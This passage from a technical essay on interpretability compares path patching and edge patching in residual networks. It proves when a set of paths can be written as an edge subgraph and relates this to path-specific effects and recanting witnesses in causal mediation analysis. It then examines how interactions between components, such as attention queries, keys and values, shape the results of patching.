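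To prove this, start with the treeified graph and mark a path as important exactly when all its edges are kept. Each copy of a component has a single route from there to the output. For example, one copy of $f_1$ feeds $y$ directly and the other feeds $f_2$. Call a route *open* if all its edges are kept and *blocked* if at least one is dropped. We want to show that every copy of a component $v$ has one of two outputs:

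- If its route to the output is open, it outputs $m_v$, the value of $v$ in the edge-patched run.
- If its route is blocked, it outputs $c_v$, the value of $v$ in the counterfactual run.

We go through the graph from input to output, reaching each component only after everything that feeds it. For the input node, the claim is the path patching rule that a copy gets $x_r$ if its whole path is kept and $x_c$ otherwise.

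For a copy of a later component $v$, we assume that the claim holds for everything that feeds it. If the route from this copy is blocked, the routes from all the copies that feed it are blocked too, because they pass through the same dropped edge. Those copies therefore supply their counterfactual values, so this copy receives the same inputs as $v$ did in the counterfactual run and outputs $c_v$.

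If the route from a copy of $v$ is open, then the route from a copy of $u$ that feeds it is open exactly when the edge $u \to v$ is kept, so the copy of $u$ supplies $m_u$ if the edge is kept and $c_u$ if it is dropped. The node $v$ receives the same inputs in the edge-patched run, so the copy of $v$ outputs $m_v$. The output node $y$ has one copy and no nodes after it, so its route counts as open. Path patching and edge patching therefore produce the same final value.

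In the example with six kept edges, the four copies of $f_0$ need only two distinct values:

| Route from $f_0$ | Status | Output of this copy |
|---|---|---|
| $f_0 \to y$ | blocked | $c_0$ |
| $f_0 \to f_1 \to y$ | open | $m_0$ |
| $f_0 \to f_2 \to y$ | blocked | $c_0$ |
| $f_0 \to f_1 \to f_2 \to y$ | open | $m_0$ |

The same holds in a network of any depth, so one counterfactual run and one patched run are enough. Miller and colleagues left treeified experiments out of their study because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. The proof shows that, for a circuit given as edges, a treeified experiment would give the same result.

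The proof requires all the values on dropped edges to come from one run of the model, but it doesn't require components to add their inputs. If we instead set dropped edges to zero, as Chen and colleagues do by default, a component whose incoming edges are all dropped outputs $f_v(0)$. This need not equal the zero we put on its dropped outgoing edges, so the claim about blocked routes fails. Setting dropped edges to their average values causes the same problem, because a nonlinear component's output on an average input generally differs from its average output. Using the values from a run of the whole model on a zero input, $x_c = 0$, would work because they all come from one run.

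The value that dropped edges carry also affects how we simplify a circuit. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov repeatedly remove components that have no kept incoming edges or no kept outgoing edges. This doesn't change the result if dropped edges carry values from a counterfactual run. A component with no kept incoming edges produces its counterfactual output, and its outgoing edges would carry that same output if we dropped them. If dropped edges carry zeros instead, removing the component could change the result.

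### The splicing test

Miller's post credits Sam Marks with an example of a path set that edge patching cannot reproduce. The path set requires an MLP to run on two different inputs and both results to reach the output. In the three-block network, $p_4$ and $p_7$ require the same of $f_1$.

We can identify exactly which path sets cause this problem. To *splice* two paths at a component $v$ that they share, we follow one path from the input to $v$ and then the other from $v$ to the output. Because the graph has no cycles, the result is always a valid path. For example, splicing $p_4$ and $p_7$ at $f_1$ gives $p_8$ if we start with $p_4$, and $p_3$ if we start with $p_7$.

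A path set is *closed under splicing* if splicing any two of its paths at any node they share gives a path that is also in the set. The test is then:

> A path set can be written as an edge subgraph if and only if it is closed under splicing.

We say a set of paths can be written as an edge subgraph if some list of edges contains every path in the set and no other complete paths. We assume the graph has one input node, with no edges entering it, and one output node, with no edges leaving it.

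If two paths use only kept edges, any path spliced from them does too, so an edge subgraph includes every splice of its own paths.

For the other direction, let $P$ be a path set that is closed under splicing, and keep every edge that appears in at least one of its paths. The resulting subgraph contains every path in $P$, so we only need to show that it contains no other paths.

Let $r$ be any complete path made of kept edges, with nodes $v_0, v_1, \ldots, v_m$, where $v_0 = x$ and $v_m = y$. We build up $r$ one edge at a time:

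1. The first edge, $v_0 \to v_1$, was kept because some path in $P$ uses it. Nothing comes before the input node, so that path starts with this edge.
2. Suppose we have found a path $p$ in $P$ that agrees with $r$ as far as $v_i$. The next edge, $v_i \to v_{i+1}$, was also kept because some path $q$ in $P$ uses it.
3. Both $p$ and $q$ pass through $v_i$. Follow $p$ to $v_i$ and $q$ from there. The result is in $P$, because $P$ is closed under splicing, and it agrees with $r$ as far as $v_{i+1}$.
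4. Repeat until we reach $y$. We now have a path in $P$ that agrees with $r$ all the way, so it is $r$.

Every complete path made of kept edges is therefore in $P$, which completes the proof.

If $P$ is not closed, the same construction gives the smallest edge subgraph that contains $P$. We can also use the construction to test whether a path set is closed without checking every pair of paths. We keep all the edges in $P$ and count the routes from the input to each node by adding up the counts of the nodes that feed it. For the edges of $p_4$ and $p_7$, there is one route to $f_0$, two to $f_1$, two to $f_2$ and four to $y$. The set $\{p_4, p_7\}$ has only two paths, so it is not closed.

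An edge subgraph that contains paths outside the path set can still give the same output as the path set, if the extra paths don't change the output on the dataset being studied. Whether they do depends on the trained model, so we have to check by running both.

The test is a known result about formal languages. If we give each component a letter, a path becomes a word and a path set becomes a set of words. A set of words is *local* if its allowed first letters, last letters and pairs of neighbouring letters determine it completely. In *Resilience for Regular Path Queries*, Amarilli, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2024) prove that a set is local exactly when it is closed under the same kind of splicing at a shared letter. They note that a textbook had stated this result as an exercise without a proof. One of their non-local sets contains $axb$ and $cxd$, but not $axd$ or $cxb$.

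Linguists and computer scientists also use a more general version. *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (2017) describes languages defined by permitted strings of length $k$ and cites work from 1971 and 2011 for two equivalent definitions. For $k = 2$, the permitted strings are pairs of neighbouring letters, which correspond to edges. For $k = 3$, a circuit would be a list of permitted triples of consecutive components, and we would need to splice two paths only where they share an edge.

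Triples are enough to separate $p_4$ and $p_7$ from the two extra paths. Path $p_3$ contains the triple $x, f_1, y$ and $p_8$ contains the triple $f_0, f_1, f_2$, and neither triple appears in $p_4$ or $p_7$. Other definitions can therefore fall between edge subgraphs and path sets, but the circuit papers discussed here use only those two.

### Counting the smallest cases

The simplest graph in which the test can fail is an hourglass. Two branches, $a_1$ and $a_2$, lead from the input to a shared node $s$, and two branches, $b_1$ and $b_2$, lead from $s$ to the output. This gives four paths:

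| | Out through $b_1$ | Out through $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| **In through $a_1$** | $a_1 \to s \to b_1$ | $a_1 \to s \to b_2$ |
| **In through $a_2$** | $a_2 \to s \to b_1$ | $a_2 \to s \to b_2$ |

An edge subgraph can include any of the branches before $s$ and any of those after it, but it then includes every path that combines them. If it contains at least one path, it includes $a_1$, $a_2$ or both, and $b_1$, $b_2$ or both. That gives $3 \times 3 = 9$ path sets, and the empty set makes 10.

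Listing all 16 path sets by size gives the same total:

| Paths in the set | Path sets of this size | Expressible as edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **10** |

The two sets of two paths that fail are the diagonals of the grid, such as $a_1 \to s \to b_1$ with $a_2 \to s \to b_2$. Each diagonal uses all eight edges, so its edge subgraph contains all four paths. Every set of three paths fails for the same reason.

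The three-block residual network contains one hourglass, at $f_1$. There are two ways to reach $f_1$ (directly or through $f_0$) and two ways to leave it (directly to $y$ or through $f_2$). The paths $p_3$, $p_4$, $p_7$ and $p_8$ pass through $f_1$, and as in the hourglass, 10 of their 16 possible subsets pass the test. Splicing two paths at $f_0$ or $f_2$ gives no new path, because there is only one way to reach $f_0$ from the input and only one way to reach the output from $f_2$.

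The other four paths, $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_5$ and $p_6$, do not pass through $f_1$. We can include or exclude each freely, which gives $2^4 = 16$ choices. In total, $16 \times 10 = 160$ of the 256 path sets can be written as edge subgraphs, and the other 96 cannot because of the combination of paths they include through $f_1$.

We can check this number by counting edge lists instead of path sets. Many of the 1,024 edge lists contain edges that lie on no complete path. If we remove these, each remaining list corresponds to exactly one path set. Leave out the direct edge $x \to y$ for now, and group the lists by how many blocks they use:

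- **No blocks:** 1 list.
- **One block:** 3 lists, because there are three blocks to choose from and both edges are then fixed.
- **Two blocks:** 15 lists. Call the earlier block $u$ and the later one $v$. We must keep $x \to u$ and $v \to y$. If we keep $u \to v$, we can choose freely whether to keep $x \to v$ and $u \to y$, which gives 4 lists. If we drop it, we need both of them, which gives 1. There are three pairs of blocks, so the total is $3 \times 5$.
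- **Three blocks:** 61 lists. If we keep both $f_0 \to f_1$ and $f_1 \to f_2$, five other edges are optional, which gives 32 lists. If we keep only $f_0 \to f_1$, then $f_1$ needs its edge to $y$, $f_2$ needs an edge from $x$, $f_0$ or both, and two other edges are optional, which gives $3 \times 4 = 12$. Keeping only $f_1 \to f_2$ also gives 12, by symmetry. If we keep neither, $f_1$ needs its edges from $x$ and to $y$. We can then keep $f_0 \to f_2$, with two other edges optional, or drop it and keep both of those edges, which gives $4 + 1 = 5$.

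These add up to 80. Including or excluding $x \to y$ doubles the number to 160, as before.

Some path sets that fail the test can still be run with edge patching if we swap the two inputs, sending the counterfactual input along the kept edges and using stored reference values everywhere else. Miller's post uses this method to patch a single path. The method works when the set of *unimportant* paths is closed under splicing, which is always true if there is only one such path.

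This is how we earlier changed $p_4$ without changing $p_8$. The seven paths left on the reference input include $p_3$, $p_7$ and $p_8$, so they fail the test at $f_1$. But we can send $x_c$ along the three edges of $p_4$ and put reference values on all the other edges.

In the hourglass, exchanging the inputs lets edge patching run all four sets of three paths, because each leaves out only one path. Edge patching can therefore run 14 of the 16 path sets in one direction or the other, all except the two diagonals. For the three-block network, the figure is $16 \times 14 = 224$ out of 256. The set containing just $p_4$ and $p_7$ is one of the 32 exceptions, and running it requires extra copies of $f_1$.

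### How the drawing of the graph changes the answer

If we draw direct edges between components, the three-block network is the smallest residual network in which the two definitions disagree. They disagree only when some node has at least two ways in and at least two ways out. A set of just two paths that enter and leave such a node differently lacks their splices, so it can't be written as edges. If every node has only one way in or only one way out, splicing never produces a new path, and every path set can be written as edges. This is true of the two-block network, where $f_0$ has one way in and $f_1$ has one way out, so all 16 of its path sets can be written as edges.

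In GPT-2 small, almost every component can make an edge subgraph differ from a path set. If we give each head a single input, 143 of the 156 heads and MLPs have at least two incoming and two outgoing edges. The exceptions are the 12 heads in the first layer, whose only incoming edge is from the embedding, and the last MLP, which has only one outgoing edge.

The answer changes if we draw the residual sum as a node. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do this in their two-block example, where $A(x) = f_0(x) + x$ feeds both $f_1$ and the output. Paths enter $A$ either directly from $x$ or through $f_0$, and leave it either directly to $y$ or through $f_1$. Because all four paths pass through $A$, only 10 of the 16 path sets can be written as sets of edges.

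Their own hypothesis is one of the failures. It says that the only unimportant path is the one from $f_0$ through $A$ to $f_1$. The important paths include $x \to f_0 \to A \to y$ and $x \to A \to f_1 \to y$, but splicing these at $A$ gives $x \to f_0 \to A \to f_1 \to y$, which the hypothesis excludes. If we instead draw direct edges, we can easily express the same claim about the same model by keeping everything except $f_0 \to f_1$.

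The difference grows with the number of blocks. When every residual sum is a node, all paths pass through every sum. For each block, an edge subgraph can let paths enter the block, skip it or do either, and these choices are independent. With $n$ blocks, this gives $3^n$ nonempty path sets, plus the empty one:

| Blocks | All path sets | Expressible with direct edges | Expressible with sums as nodes |
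|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 256 | 160 | 28 |

Conmy and colleagues note that a graph's connections must be faithful to the model's computation, but that this requirement alone does not determine which connections to draw. Redrawing the graph can make a path set pass the test it failed before. Suppose we replace $f_1$ with two identical copies, one that feeds only $y$ and one that feeds only $f_2$. Path $p_4$ goes through the first copy and $p_7$ through the second, so the two paths now share only the input and output nodes. Their six edges contain no other complete path, so the edge subgraph equals the path set. The treeified graph copies components until each copy has only one outgoing edge, so every path set can be written as a list of edges.

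## The same distinction in causal mediation analysis

Statisticians had to choose between paths and edges before interpretability researchers did. In causal mediation analysis, they measure how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through intermediate variables, called mediators. For example, a drug might help patients directly but harm them through a side effect. The variables form a graph without cycles, where the treatment corresponds to a network's input and the outcome to its output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to language models in 2020, but intervened on neurons and attention heads, not on paths.

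With patients, unlike networks, each variable also depends on unmeasured factors that vary from person to person, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Some effects that are easy to define are therefore impossible to estimate.

### An effect named for paths but defined by edges

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, introduced the path-specific effect, and Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, restated the definition. It starts from an edge subgraph $g$ that contains the paths of interest. Let $a$ be the treatment value we want to study and $a^*$ the baseline, such as no treatment. In the original model, each variable $V_i$ is a function $f_i$ of its parents in the graph and the unmeasured factors $u$. The modified model computes

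$$V_i = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\; pa_i^*(\bar g),\; u\big).$$

Here $pa_i(g)$ are the parents whose edge to $V_i$ is in $g$, and they keep their current values. The other parents, $pa_i^*(\bar g)$, take the values they would have under $a^*$. The path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment goes from $a^*$ to $a$ in this modified model.

This is edge patching, with $a$ as the reference input and $a^*$ as the counterfactual input. (Pearl instead calls $a^*$ the reference value.) The definition therefore matches path patching in general only if the chosen paths are closed under splicing.

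Later work has the same ambiguity. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) starts from any set of active paths and warns that every edge of a blocked path may also lie on an active one. However, its formula treats a parent as active whenever its edge lies on some active path, so it also includes the splices. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (2019) selects parents the same way.

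*Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (Ou, He and Nabi, 2026) defines the effect by individual paths. It gives each variable a separate version for every route from that variable to the outcome. If a mediator $M$ affects the outcome $Y$ both directly and through $L$, it has two versions, $M^{(Y)}$ and $M^{(L,Y)}$, which may have different values. The treeified graph copies nodes for the same reason, so that a node can have different values on different paths.

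### The AZT example

Avin and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients may take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. In the model, survival depends directly on AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers, while headaches affect it only through painkillers.

Suppose we want to know how the antibiotics change AZT's effect on survival. We can ask what would happen if patients took AZT but the antibiotics affected survival as they would have without AZT. This means blocking the edge from antibiotics to survival. We can ask the same question about painkillers:

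| Path | Antibiotics question | Painkillers question |
|---|---|---|
| AZT → survival | open | open |
| AZT → pneumonia → survival | open | open |
| AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival | blocked | open |
| AZT → headaches → painkillers → survival | open | blocked |

Experiments can answer only the question about painkillers, although the two questions look alike. Avin and colleagues explain this with a rule for moving blocks. If every edge out of a variable is blocked, blocking the edges into it instead leaves the effect unchanged.

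For painkillers, the block moves from painkillers → survival to headaches → painkillers, and then to AZT → headaches. The question is now what would happen if AZT did everything it normally does except cause headaches. Two experiments are enough to answer it:

$$P(\text{survival}) = \sum_h P(\text{survival under AZT, with headaches set to } h)\; P(\text{headaches} = h \text{ without AZT}).$$

For antibiotics, we can move the block from the edge antibiotics → survival back to pneumonia → antibiotics, but no further, because the edge pneumonia → survival is open. We would need to know whether each patient gets pneumonia with AZT, to work out pneumonia's direct effect on survival, and whether the same patient gets it without AZT, to work out its effect through antibiotics.

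### Recanting witnesses

Pearl had left open the question of which edge subgraphs have effects we can estimate. The answer of Avin and colleagues is that experiments cannot determine the effect if there is a variable $W$, other than the treatment, with

- an unblocked path from the treatment to $W$,
- an unblocked path from $W$ to the outcome, and
- a blocked path from $W$ to the outcome.

If there is no such variable, experiments can determine the effect, provided that no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables. The variable $W$ is called a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story, because it has to respond to one treatment value along one path and to a different value along another. In the antibiotics question, $W$ is pneumonia.

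To prove the impossibility, Avin and colleagues construct two models that agree on every experiment but disagree on the path-specific effect. There are three equally common types of patient, and a variable $R$ that depends on the treatment and the patient's type:

| Patient type | First model, untreated | First model, treated | Second model, untreated | Second model, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
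| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, $R$ is 1 for two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated patients. But the treatment changes $R$ for every patient in the first model and for only one patient in three in the second.

Now let $V$ be a copy of $R$. The outcome is 1 if $R$ or $V$ is 1, and otherwise it is 1 with probability $1/2$. If we block the direct edge from $R$ to the outcome, that edge carries the untreated value of $R$, while $V$ carries the treated value. In the first model, one of the two is always 1, so the outcome is always 1. In the second model, both are 0 for type 3, so the probability that the outcome is 1 is $2/3 + 1/3 \times 1/2 = 5/6$. No experiment can determine which number is right.

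### Node, edge and path interventions

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, arrange interventions by how finely they divide a treatment's influence:

- A **node intervention** sets a variable to one value for all its effects.
- An **edge intervention** sets the value that a variable passes along particular outgoing edges, so different edges can carry different values.
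- A **path intervention** sets the value separately for each path that starts at the variable.

Node interventions are a special case of edge interventions, because we can give the same value to all the edges leaving a node. Edge interventions are a special case of path interventions, because we can give the same value to all paths that begin with the same edge. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen suggest nicotine-free cigarettes as a practical example of an edge intervention. If smoking affected cardiovascular disease only through nicotine, these cigarettes would remove that effect of smoking and leave its other effects in place.

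A path intervention is *edge consistent* if all paths that begin with the same edge carry the same value. When every path carries either $a$ or $a^*$, this means no included path shares its first edge with an excluded path.

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that a path intervention is identifiable, meaning that we can work out its result from observed data, if and only if it is edge consistent. The theorem assumes that we observe all the variables in the graph and that the unmeasured factors behind different variables are independent. For instance, a patient's mediator under treatment must be independent of the outcome the patient would have without treatment at a given mediator value. In general, no trial can test this assumption, because it concerns the same patient both with and without treatment. Under weaker assumptions that an ideal trial could test, only interventions equivalent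 to node interventions are identifiable.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) treats a recanting witness as a special case of edge inconsistency. Suppose $W$ is a recanting witness, and let $L$ be the first variable after the treatment on the unblocked path from the treatment to $W$. An included path and an excluded path both pass through $L$ on their way to $W$, so they share the edge from the treatment to $L$, and $L$ is a recanting witness too. The paper therefore looks for witnesses only among the variables that the treatment affects directly.

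*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes a case with the same graph as the two-block residual network. The treatment $A$ affects $Z$, $M$ and the outcome $Y$, while $Z$ affects $M$ and $Y$, and $M$ affects $Y$. If we switch the four paths to the baseline one at a time, we get five outcomes:

| Path switched at this step | Resulting outcome | Identifiable |
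|---|---|---|
| None | $Y(a, Z(a), M(a, Z(a)))$ | yes |
| $A \to Y$ | $Y(a^*, Z(a), M(a, Z(a)))$ | yes |
| $A \to Z \to Y$ | $Y(a^*, Z(a^*), M(a, Z(a)))$ | no |
| $A \to Z \to M \to Y$ | $Y(a^*, Z(a^*), M(a, Z(a^*)))$ | yes |
| $A \to M \to Y$ | $Y(a^*, Z(a^*), M(a^*, Z(a^*)))$ | yes |

The two paths through $Z$ share the edge $A \to Z$. We can estimate their combined effect by subtracting the fourth outcome from the second, but we can't tell how much of it comes from each path.

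Linear models are an exception. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that every path intervention is identifiable if each variable is a linear function of its parents plus independent, normally distributed noise. A small example shows why linearity helps. Suppose that

$$R = \alpha A + \varepsilon_R, \qquad V = \beta R + \varepsilon_V, \qquad Y = \gamma R + \lambda V + \varepsilon_Y.$$

A patient's two values of $R$ differ by exactly $\alpha(a - a^*)$ because the noise $\varepsilon_R$ is the same in both and cancels, so we don't need to observe both values for any one patient. The effect along $A \to R \to V \to Y$ is $\alpha\beta\lambda(a - a^*)$, the product of the coefficients on its edges and the change in $A$, regardless of the effects along other paths.

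### Edge interventions and edge subgraphs

An edge intervention on a treatment changes only edges that leave the treatment, whereas an edge subgraph can drop edges anywhere in the graph. For example, we can block the edge from antibiotics to survival, but no edge intervention on AZT does the same, because the edge from AZT to pneumonia would need to carry both treatment values. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) also distinguishes edge interventions from path-specific effects. If the unmeasured factors are independent, edge interventions are always identifiable, but path-specific effects may not be.

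Edge consistency is therefore stricter than the splicing test, and every edge-consistent path set is closed under splicing. If we splice two of its paths at a component after the input, the new path begins with the same edge as one of the originals, so it is also in the set. The formula of Robins and colleagues therefore includes no unwanted splices when the effect is identifiable.

The reverse does not hold. Dropping only $f_0 \to f_1$ from the two-block network leaves an edge subgraph in which $f_0$ is a recanting witness, because the patched formula contains both $f_0(x_r)$ and $f_0(x_c)$.

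Four edges leave the input in the three-block network. For each of these edges, an edge-consistent set includes either all or none of the paths that begin with it, so there are $2^4 = 16$ edge-consistent sets.

| What we can choose | Path sets in the three-block network |
|---|---|
| One value for the whole input | 2 |
| A value for each edge leaving the input | 16 |
| Any edge subgraph | 160 |
| Any set of paths | 256 |

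Of the 160 path sets that we can write as edge subgraphs, 144 contain a recanting witness. If the blocks were variables measured in patients, only the effects along the other 16 would be identifiable in general.

### What changes when we can rerun the functions

In a trained network, we know every function and can run it on any input. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention logic gates in a digital circuit as a case where one might be able to construct a unit's responses to two conflicting treatments. Similarly, we can compute a network component's outputs $f_0(x_r)$ and $f_0(x_c)$, store both, and pass either one to any later component. No unmeasured factor varies between the two runs, so a recanting witness does not prevent us from computing the effect.

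For example, take the two-block network with $f_0(x) = 2x$, $f_1(z) = z^2$, $x_r = 1$ and $x_c = 0$. If we switch the paths in the same order as in the table for $A$, $Z$ and $M$, the outputs are 12, 11, 9, 1 and 0. The value 9 would not be identifiable in patients, but here we can compute it by running $f_0$ twice.

The remaining question is partly how much computation each definition requires. An edge-consistent path set needs only one value per component, because only edges that leave the input carry counterfactual values. An edge subgraph needs up to two values per component, and an arbitrary path set may need many more.

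The result can also be hard to interpret. In the example, switching $x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to y$ lowers the output from 9 to 1, so this path seems to contribute 8. If we switch $x \to f_1 \to y$ first, the output falls from 9 to 4, and switching $x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to y$ then lowers it from 4 to 0, so the same path seems to contribute only 4. Both calculations are exact, but they differ because the effect of the path depends on what the other paths carry.

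Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, argue that transformers always have this problem, because the residual stream carries information around any component we patch. If we treat the embedding as the treatment, any component before the patched one is a recanting witness, because it affects the output both through the patched component and around it.

They measured the consequences for GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. When they ran the model on the reference input and gave head 9.9 its counterfactual output, the logit difference in favor of the right name fell by only 0.294. When they ran the model on the counterfactual input and gave the head its reference output, the difference rose by 2.575. Head 9.9 ranks twelfth of the model's 144 heads by the first measure and first by the second, so a researcher who uses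 only one measure could badly misjudge the head's importance.

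## Which interactions each definition keeps

Inputs to a component interact when their joint effect on it is not the sum of their separate effects. The effect of one path then depends on the others. Path sets and edge subgraphs keep different interactions, so they can give different outputs for what looks like the same circuit.

### One graph, three kinds of component

In the hourglass graph, branches $a$ and $b$ feed into a shared component $m$, which feeds into branches $c$ and $d$. Each branch copies its input, so $a = b = x$ and $c = d = m(a, b)$, and the output is $y = c + d$. The reference input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0.

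Suppose we keep only the paths $a \to m \to c$ and $b \to m \to d$. These two paths form one of the diagonals that no edge subgraph can express. In the transformer example from Joseph Miller's post *How To Do Patching Fast*, the branches are attention heads and $m$ is an MLP.

Evaluating the path set requires two copies of $m$. The copy that feeds $c$ receives $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the copy that feeds $d$ receives $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the output is $m(1,0) + m(0,1)$. The two paths together use every edge, so the edge subgraph gives the same output as the full model, $2m(1,1)$.

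| Component $m$ | Full model | Path set | Edge subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, $ab$ (AND) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum, $a + b$ | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Maximum (OR) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the sum, half of the paths keep half of the effect. With the product, the path set keeps none of the effect, because neither copy of $m$ receives both of its inputs. With the maximum, it keeps the whole effect, because each copy needs only one input.

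We can measure the interaction at $m$ as

$$I = m(1,1) - m(1,0) - m(0,1) + m(0,0),$$

which is 1 for the product, 0 for the sum and −1 for the maximum. If $T$ is the total effect, meaning the change in $y$ when the whole input changes, the path set falls short of the full model by $T/2 + I$. The first part is the cost of leaving out two of the four paths. The second part is the interaction.

A path set keeps the interaction between two paths at a component if they follow the same route from there to the output. This is because each copy of a component in the treeified graph has only one route to the output, so two paths meet in the same copy only if they share that route. If we keep $a \to m \to c$ and $b \to m \to c$ instead, the copy of $m$ that feeds $c$ receives both inputs, and with the product the output is 1. An edge subgraph keeps the interaction between all the inputs to a component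 that it includes, and the component sends the result along every kept outgoing edge.

### When path effects add up

The effects of paths measured separately don't necessarily add up to the total effect. In the hourglass, we can measure these separate effects by patching one path at a time and recording how far the output falls.

| Component $m$ | Effect of each path | Sum over four paths | Total effect |
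|---|---|---|---|
| Product (AND) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum (OR) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With the product, changing either input of $m$ removes the whole signal to $c$, so we count that signal twice. With the maximum, the other input still carries the signal, so we never count it. In general, the four effects add up to $T + 2I$. If we instead start from the counterfactual input and restore one path at a time, the effects add up to $T - 2I$, which is 0 for the product and 4 for both the sum and the maximum.

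In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a small model that computes $a + b - ab$. Two of its paths go straight to the output and two go through the product. Removing one path at a time and adding up the effects gives $a + b - 2ab$, which counts the product twice. Keeping one path at a time and adding up the effects gives $a + b$, which omits the product.

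The proposed alternative moves the input gradually from the counterfactual value to the reference value, multiplies the gradients along the path at each step, and adds up the results. Each path through the product then receives $-ab/2$, and the contributions sum to the correct output. In this model, the result equals the Shapley value, which averages a path's effect over every choice of which other paths to patch.

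However, even when the shares add up, we cannot tell from them how the paths work together. In the hourglass, each path has a Shapley value of $1/2$ for both the product and the maximum, so the shares sum to 2 in both cases. But removing one path lowers the product by 1 and leaves the maximum unchanged.

The effects of single paths add up without any averaging if the written-out formula is a sum of terms that each depend on only one copy of the input. In a residual network, this is a strict condition, because each component receives a plain sum. Suppose that a component's output on $a + b$ always splits into a part that depends on $a$ and a part that depends on $b$. Setting each input to zero in turn gives

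$$f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) - f(0).$$

The only continuous functions that satisfy this for all inputs are linear functions plus a constant. Path effects therefore add up reliably only where components act linearly, though they may nearly add up on a particular pair of inputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the signals that bypass it is at most the product of how far the component's output changes, how far those signals change, and how strongly the rest of the model curves between the two inputs.

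Interactions are large in at least some real circuits. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), disabling GPT-2 small's eleven main and backup heads for the name-completion task together lowers the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, while the drops from disabling each head alone add up to only 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the combined drop was roughly equal to the sum of the individual drops.

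Interactions can even reverse the sign of an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the 118 heads outside the published circuit for this task. This lowered the preference for the right name by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's own 26 heads were already patched. Both experiments intervened on whole heads, but a head affects the output only through its paths, so the same dependence must appear among the paths.

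Testing every combination of components is impractical because $k$ components have $2^k$ subsets. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that first-order approximations require less computation but ignore all interactions.

### Queries, keys and values

Every attention head multiplies its attention weights by its values. Suppose a head gives weight $p$ to a token with value $v$, and all other tokens have value zero, so the head outputs $pv$. Let $p = 0.9$ and $v = 1$ on the reference input, and $p = 0.1$ and $v = 0$ on the counterfactual input.

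| Paths on the reference input | Output of the head |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Only those that set the weight | 0 |
| Only those that set the value | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The interaction is 0.8, which equals $(p_r - p_c)(v_r - v_c)$, the change in attention weight times the change in value. A path through the key matters here only together with a path through the value. The key path alone makes the head attend to the right token but copy the counterfactual content. If the counterfactual values differ between tokens, the key path alone can still change the output, but only by changing how the head mixes those values.

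Queries and keys interact in the same way, because the head takes their dot product. The attention weights also sum to one, so raising the score of one token lowers the weight of the others.

For a path set to keep these interactions, the paths through the query, key and value must leave the head by the same route. They always do in the two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to study induction, because only the output comes after the induction heads. Their results also look like those of an AND, since the shares that the separate tests of query, key and value left unexplained add up to 134%, but the combined test left only 72% unexplained.

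In a deeper model, a path set might include one path that enters an attention head through its key input and continues through a later MLP, and another that enters the same head through its value input and goes straight to the output. The path set then runs two copies of the head. The copy feeding the MLP has the right attention weights but the wrong values, and the copy feeding the output has the right values but the wrong attention weights. An edge subgraph with the same edges runs the head once, with the right attention weights and the right values.

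Freezing the attention weights, as Elhage and colleagues did, avoids this difficulty by making the head linear in its values. But the resulting paths cannot explain why the head attends where it does.

Some heads in GPT-2 small seem to matter only through interactions like these. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined nine heads that detect the repeated name and pass on its position, which later heads use to direct their attention. When they gave these heads their counterfactual outputs in a reference run, all nine ranked in the top 26 of the model's 144 heads by the damage caused. But when they restored the heads one at a time in a counterfactual run, only one of the nine ranked in the top 26, and the lowest ranked 139th. The counterfactual sentences contain no repeated name, so a repeated name's position is of no use to the rest of the model.

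### Moving an MLP's interactions into a separate term

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, try to make the paths through an MLP independent by splitting its output. With $X$ as the layer's input, they write

$$\mathrm{mlp}(\mathrm{attn}(X) + X) = \mathrm{mlp}(\mathrm{attn}(X)) + \mathrm{mlp}(X) + \mathrm{Cps}(X).$$

The first two terms are the MLP's outputs on each input alone. The last term, called the compensation component, is the remainder, so the equation holds for any function. When the counterfactual value is zero, this term is the interaction between the two inputs, apart from a constant.

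In practice, they split each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 terms:

- the layer's input, which passes through unchanged
- the outputs of the 12 heads
- the MLP applied to the layer's input alone
- the MLP applied to each head's output alone, which gives 12 terms
- two compensation terms, one for interactions among the heads and one for interactions between the heads and the layer's input
- a term for the biases, which are constants learned in training

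The 29 terms add up exactly to the layer's output, but paths run only through the first 26, so no path contains a compensation term.

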